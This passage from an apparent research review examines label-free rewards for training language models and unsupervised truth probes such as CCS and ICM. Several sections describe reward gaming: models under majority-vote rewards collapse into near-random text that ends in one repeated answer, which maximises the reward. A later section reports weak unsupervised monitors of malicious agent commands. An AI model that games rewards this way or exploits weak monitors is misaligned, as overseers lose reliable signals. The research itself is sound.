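A reward can raise math scores even if it carries no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2025) found that rewards for format alone, and even for wrong answers, also improved Qwen2.5-Math models. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

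This is puzzling because random rewards raise a given solution's probability as often as they lower it. One explanation is that the training algorithm limits how much a single update can change that probability, and that this limit favors ways of reasoning the model already uses often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which may work well on these problems. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study that found this effect too small to matter, observed gains in other model families, and attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model.

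Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining text. Given 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that faulty rewards make Qwen2.5-Math retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Contamination would also inflate the results of majority voting, since a partly memorized answer is likely to win the vote and to be right.

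The prompt also affects the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to such changes. As in the ICM experiments, a poor prompt can make the gain from training look larger. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) randomly rewarded OLMo 2's responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem accompanied the strings, so training on random rewards can strengthen behavior that the prompt has already brought out.

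These explanations are compatible, and the experiments differ too much to show how much each contributes. They make a large gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5-Math model trained with majority voting weak evidence that it learned anything from the votes. Llama's 15-point gain with TTRL is smaller but more convincing, because random rewards did little for Llama models. A stronger test would train copies of the same model separately with votes, random rewards and an answer key, then test them on problems written after the model's release.

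### Why longer training collapses

When Shafayat and colleagues kept training a model on DAPO with majority-vote rewards, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with the answer key continued to improve accuracy slowly. The majority-vote reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward, since 32 identical answers always match their own majority. An answer key would reward that answer only on the few problems where it is correct.

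He et al. tested whether better settings or a different reward could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five label-free rewards, tuning each one separately, and all five improved accuracy at first and later reduced it. Accuracy declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short solutions, because every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities. Entropy rewards produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

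The model collapsed sooner with more votes per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. More votes make each label more reliable, but they also seem to make the model converge faster on the answers it already gives most often.

Larger models didn't stay stable for longer either. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 became unstable well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Zuo and colleagues had found that TTRL helped larger models more, but they ran it on small sets of test questions. Most of the later studies used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how models well above that size would behave in long runs.

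Whether training stays stable depends heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, while a Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions remained stable throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly found that majority voting failed in long runs on every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Self-certainty failed on every model, collapsing on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after about 200 steps.

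Small training sets are safer. In He and colleagues' 600-step tests, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. With few problems, the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. All its solutions to that problem then get the same reward, so the reward stops changing the model. This explains why TTRL can work on 30 AIME problems even though the same reward makes a model trained on thousands collapse.

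Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for larger datasets:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with correct answers to 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems. This works well but needs a small answer key.
- They took all labels from the original model instead of letting the updated model vote again. Training was more stable and about as effective.
- They kept only the third of the problems on which the original model's votes agreed most. This needs no correct answers, and the model kept improving for three passes. It ended up about as accurate as a model trained with the key on all of DAPO.

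The last result is the most encouraging for label-free training, but choosing problems on which the model's answers are already consistent also excludes the problems it can learn the most from.

A program can sometimes check answers when there is no answer key. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check solutions so that a popular wrong answer isn't automatically accepted. He and colleagues had models check their own answers to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy kept rising without collapsing, but checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, and few open-ended tasks are this easy to check.

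### How much is sharpening

Most label-free gains seem to come from sharpening, which means giving more probability to answers the model already preferred. If a model gives the correct answer to the shirt problem, $50, in 60% of its attempts, a vote among many attempts is almost always right. Training can make the model give the winning answer every time. This raises its accuracy on the problem from 60% to 100%, but the model still can't solve any problem that a vote couldn't solve before training.

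He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with an entropy reward on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. On the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Another test measures the accuracy of votes as well as single answers. Pure sharpening improves single answers but leaves the vote unchanged. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on the same problems using either votes or an answer key, then sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem.

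| Training reward | Gain for a single answer | Gain for a vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Answer key | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Voting achieves 90% of the answer key's improvement on single answers, but only about a quarter of its improvement in the vote. Sharpening can't explain improvement in the vote, so measuring only single answers overstates how close voting comes to the key. These were short runs on one model, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

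The small improvement in the vote must come partly from something the model learned from its own answers to other problems. The original model's vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After majority-vote training on other problems, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Across the 134 problems, only about 4% of the votes that had been right became wrong.

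Wilson and colleagues traced this to how a model learns from many problems at once. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, each problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label on the shirt problem therefore has little effect unless wrong labels on other problems push the model the same way. Randomly flipping up to 30% of correct rewards didn't change the average direction of the update. Flipping 20% according to solution length turned the update most of the way toward an unrelated direction, and flipping 31% this way made it point slightly away from the correct one. Majority-voting errors behaved like random flips on all five models tested, including two Llama models.

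The same difference between random and shared errors determines how much harm wrong preference labels do. It also suggests that majority voting should fail on misconceptions that affect many problems in the same way. Even in mathematics, the errors don't cancel completely. Over nine training steps they built up slightly faster than independent errors would, and these runs ended long before the point where other models collapsed.

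TTRL provides the strongest evidence of gains beyond sharpening. Sharpening each problem separately can't make a model more accurate than its own majority vote. He et al. report that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 50.8% of problems right by voting among 1,024 answers, while after TTRL its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. They say the test was AIME 2024, but the trained score matches the one Zuo et al. give for AMC, so they probably named the wrong test. Part of the 17-point gain may come from the model learning to finish its solutions or recalling leaked problems, because Qwen2.5-Math models also improve with random rewards.

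## When unsupervised labels follow the wrong concept

On most of the benchmarks where unsupervised labels came close to gold labels, the concept the researchers wanted was also the one most salient to the model. If another concept is more salient, an unsupervised method can produce consistent, confident labels for that concept instead.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 political claims. Half are true, half are left-wing, and a claim's truth is unrelated to its politics. We could label either the true claims or the left-wing claims "True". The two sets of labels would differ on half of the claims, but both would be consistent, and anyone who spotted the pattern could predict each label from the rest. A small language model can often tell a claim's politics from the wording, but it has to know the facts to tell whether the claim is correct. Suppose it gives each political label a probability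 of 95% and each truth label 70% (invented numbers). At α = 50, ICM's score is then −256 for the political labels and −1,783 for the truth labels. ICM searches for the highest score, so it should choose the political labels, and a better search would choose them more reliably.

The task description defines "True" as factually correct, which steers the model away from labeling by the wrong concept. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this effect is.

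### Why consistency can't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nothing in the CCS loss favors truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If the question has the feature, the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement a probability of 0. If it doesn't, the probe swaps the two probabilities. They always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.

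A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Take any probe, pick the questions on which you would like the opposite answer, and replace both probabilities with one minus their value. The consistency term doesn't change, because

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² = ((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)².

The confidence term doesn't change either, after a small correction that makes it treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. So for any probe and any list of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss.

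The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A weighted sum of activations can't express every feature. The feature that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and there is no general reason why these should favor truth.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film-review prompts with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50% for every unsupervised method. Two simple clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

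A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the reviewer's. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers also wrote in the prompt that everyone copies Alice's answers, and they ended it with "I think it is", so her opinion was a sensible guess at the next word. They note that the probes may only have detected whether the last word matched Alice's.

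In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice naming the topic of a text correctly unless it was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for most other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. A developer who tested one of the affected probes only on films and animals would have found nothing wrong. But the sentence being judged began with "Alice says", so a probe that predicted her answer was literally correct. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that "true" was ambiguous in that prompt than that CCS made a mistake.

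Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem even if they use stricter consistency rules. A model that predicts internet text well has to represent what many kinds of people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent. Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar's group thinks there are too many to list, because political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people could each have a feature that looks like truth.

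Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability to address this problem. It should rule out random words, because no familiar concept connects them with the content of a review. It is less clear why it would rule out a point of view. ICM's success at recovering the opinions of Jordanians or Republicans suggests that a base model contains many coherent sets of opinions, and that ICM can find whichever one the prompt specifies.

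### The poem test

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who prefers poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the better one according to the gold labels. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's accuracy was no better than chance.

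No method could have passed without more information, because nothing in the poems or the instructions revealed the preference. The test still shows what ICM does when the model's representation of the task doesn't include the intended concept. It labels the poems anyway, presumably by some ordinary notion of quality, without reporting a problem.

Human annotators given the same instruction would do no better. But people can supply the missing preference by labeling a few pairs themselves or by adding "prefer poems that mention the sun" to the prompt. The problem is harder when the prompt already names the right concept and the labels follow another one.

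### Professors, politics and toxic comments

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested such cases with a wider range of methods. Besides CCS, they tried bootstrapping, as a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute, and principal component analysis (PCA), the simpler method that had done almost as well as CCS in earlier tests. They also tried easy-to-hard generalization, in which a probe learns from labeled examples of an easy task and then judges a hard one. Their easy task was to say whether one number is larger than another.

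The prompt always named the concept they wanted. In each dataset, a second feature competed with it:

| Dataset | Wanted concept | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Which solution is correct | A professor agrees with one solution | Most methods lost over 10 points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is correct | One solution has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Which solution is correct | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
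| LIAR | Whether a political statement is factually correct | Political leaning | All methods except PCA ensembles matched leaning better |
| Civil Comments | Whether a comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well or better |

In the first test, the researchers added a line saying that a professor had given a certain answer, and chose at random whether that answer was correct. A professor's answer is good evidence in ordinary text, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama had to judge the solutions without working through the problem, so following the professor was a reasonable strategy. But it was useless here, and it would be useless or harmful on real data in which an authority is confidently wrong.

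The LIAR result is more worrying because nobody added anything to the data. The statements come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and their accuracy is unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. Nearly every method's labels still matched leaning better when the prompt asked about accuracy, so a developer who wanted fact-checks would have received political labels. This may be because a model of this size probably doesn't know whether many of the statements are true.

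Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's agreement is more salient than punctuation, which is more salient than tense. They infer this ranking from the drops in accuracy, without measuring salience separately. So salience explains these failures afterwards, but developers can't yet use it to predict which dataset will cause the next one.

If anything, the tests favored the unsupervised probes, because the researchers used gold labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true" and took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified math problems.

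### Too few bad examples

CCS also has trouble if nearly all the training examples have the same label. Before training, it subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and does the same for the "No" statements. If every example is a harmless list of computer commands and the question is whether it looks suspicious, "Yes" is always false and "No" is always true. The difference between the two averages then includes the difference between false and true, so subtracting the averages removes that difference from the data.

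On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and don't explain it.

They ran a more practical test on Ctrl-Z, a set of command sequences from an AI agent. In some sequences the agent only did its assigned task, while in others it also downloaded and ran dummy malware. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

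With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, because it never used the unbalanced training set. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama it scored 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS scored on a balanced set.

Even a detector at 0.87 would be hard to use in practice. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about 38% of the safe sequences to catch 90% of the malicious ones, and a detector at 0.75 has to flag 63%. Among 10,000 sequences of which 100 are malicious, the detector at 0.87 would catch 90 and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

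In their summary on the forum LessWrong, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues write that unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, where half the sequences were malicious. They blame salient features such as length. A method could also partly separate safe from malicious sequences by style, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

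### Confidence on questions with no right answer

The third challenge was to recognize when a question has no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give very high or very low truth scores to the math solutions and middling ones to the opinions. They measured this as

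relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²),

where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for math and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. If opinions all got the same score as the average math solution, the result would be 100%. If the two kinds of scores had the same distribution, it would be 50%.

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some scored above 0.8 AUROC on the math. If the averages are equal, a value below 60% means that scores on political topics such as gun rights were spread at least 82% as widely as the math scores, so the methods were nearly as confident about politics as about math.

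The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell math from politics, which the researchers concede happened partly because the mixture was unrealistic. Bootstrapping treated the opinions as ordinary factual questions and labeled all the liberal ones correct. A reward model trained on labels like these would reward one side's opinions as facts.

Commenters on the forum post by Wen and colleagues disagreed about how much overconfidence matters. One reader argued that an assistant could exploit rewards that are high but uncertain. Fabien Roger, who worked on both studies, replied that the bigger danger is a reward model that scores very bad answers above very good ones, and that rescaling its confidence wouldn't help with that. This seems right for bootstrapping's political labels, because making them less confident would still leave the liberal answers ranked higher.

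### What ensembles and easy cases add

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble, which combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some track truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. Before adding a probe, one version reverses it if it disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. Like a majority vote among annotators, an ensemble can remove errors that vary from probe to probe, but it keeps a mistake that most probes share.

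The second remedy adds labeled easy cases, which are used either to train a probe together with the CCS loss or to weight an ensemble of probes. Each probe's weight in the ensemble is proportional to e^(10 × (AUROC − 0.5)), with AUROC measured on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with an AUROC of 0.5.

No method did well on all three challenges. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to overcome the distraction of political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't overcome that of toxicity on Civil Comments. Easy labels gave the best results on malicious commands, but only with the larger model. Cluster-norm, a technique meant to suppress distracting features, made no appreciable difference on the math problems with the professor.

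The study tested only prompting and probes. It didn't test fine-tuning or ICM, the methods that matter most for training assistants. Fine-tuning on unsupervised labels might spread a wrong concept more thoroughly, or it might average out some of the error. The base models were also much weaker than today's. Truth may be more salient in a model that knows more facts, but such a model may also represent more accurately what its users want to hear.

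### When each kind of label fails

Human annotators usually know which concept they are meant to judge, but they can't always tell whether an answer satisfies it. They also share errors, such as trusting a confident tone. Canavan and colleagues cite work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing but no more accurate.

| Situation | Human labels | Unsupervised labels |
|---|---|---|
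| The preference is unusual but easy to explain | Good, with clear instructions | Poor, unless the prompt explains it |
| The task is familiar and no other feature stands out | Noisy but usable | Often close to gold labels |
| Politics or an authority's opinion stands out more than truth | Depends on the annotators' care and biases | Likely to follow the wrong concept |
| The model knows the answer and people don't | Poor | Possibly good, if truth is salient |
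| A false belief is common among people and in the pretraining text | Poor | Probably poor |

The last row is a problem for the main argument for unsupervised labels, that they could escape human error. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, warn that their methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. Human annotators also fail in these cases. ICM's good results on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, don't show that it can handle them, because its consistency rule there used information from the gold labels.

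Shared human errors can also go unnoticed, since annotators who make the same mistake agree. But on most tasks, experts with enough time can check a sample of the labels. Unsupervised methods would be most useful on tasks where nobody can do this. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A detector that tracked the wrong concept could run for a long time before a disaster exposed it.

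Labels for political leaning can be as predictable and consistent as labels for truth, and the CCS loss can be equally low, so you couldn't tell from the method's own metrics that it had found the wrong concept. Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence that they found the right one, because Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

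To test for this problem without gold labels, a developer can have the professor endorse first one solution and then the other, and count how often the label changes. A label that changes with the endorsement depends on more than correctness. This test only works for distractions the developer can think of and insert.

### Choosing the concept with a few labels or a written rule

Defenders of unsupervised methods can reply that people only need to label enough examples to show which concept they mean. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an unsupervised method proposes 128 ways of labeling a dataset, one of which is right 80% of the time while the others are at chance. If their errors are independent, the one that best fits 100 trusted labels will almost always be the accurate one. With only 20 trusted labels, at least one of the others would often fit as well or better by luck.

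*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) follows this plan for ordinary classifiers. It learns several different interpretations of ambiguous training labels, then uses a few labels from the new data to choose among them. It did substantially better than earlier methods when the training labels were highly ambiguous. Some evidence suggests the plan could also help ICM. In the survey tests, four well-chosen correct answers improved ICM's predictions for Nigeria far more than four random ones.

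But trusted labels can separate two concepts only if they include cases where the concepts differ. A few fact-checked statements from both parties would distinguish truth from political leaning. Comparisons of numbers might not, because they don't favor either party. This may be why easy labels helped so unevenly in the stress tests.

Truth is much harder to separate from what a careful person would believe, because people can only supply trusted labels where they can work out the answer, and there both concepts give the same label. Roger makes a related point in the comments on Wen and colleagues' post. His hopes for the method depend on whether it works when a model can predict what people want to hear and that differs from the model's own beliefs.

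A written principle is the other way to select a concept, but the evidence for it is mixed. Bootstrapping followed a prompt to identify sexually explicit comments in Civil Comments, but not a prompt to judge factual correctness in LIAR. Wording can matter a lot. Farquhar and colleagues found that instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths improved unsupervised accuracy on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla, though less consistently with two other models. They could not tell beforehand which wording would work best, and needed gold labels to find out.

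Wen and colleagues suggest having AI systems help people check how a model interprets each principle. Nobody has yet shown that such checks would catch a model that applies a principle correctly wherever people can judge the answer but differently elsewhere.
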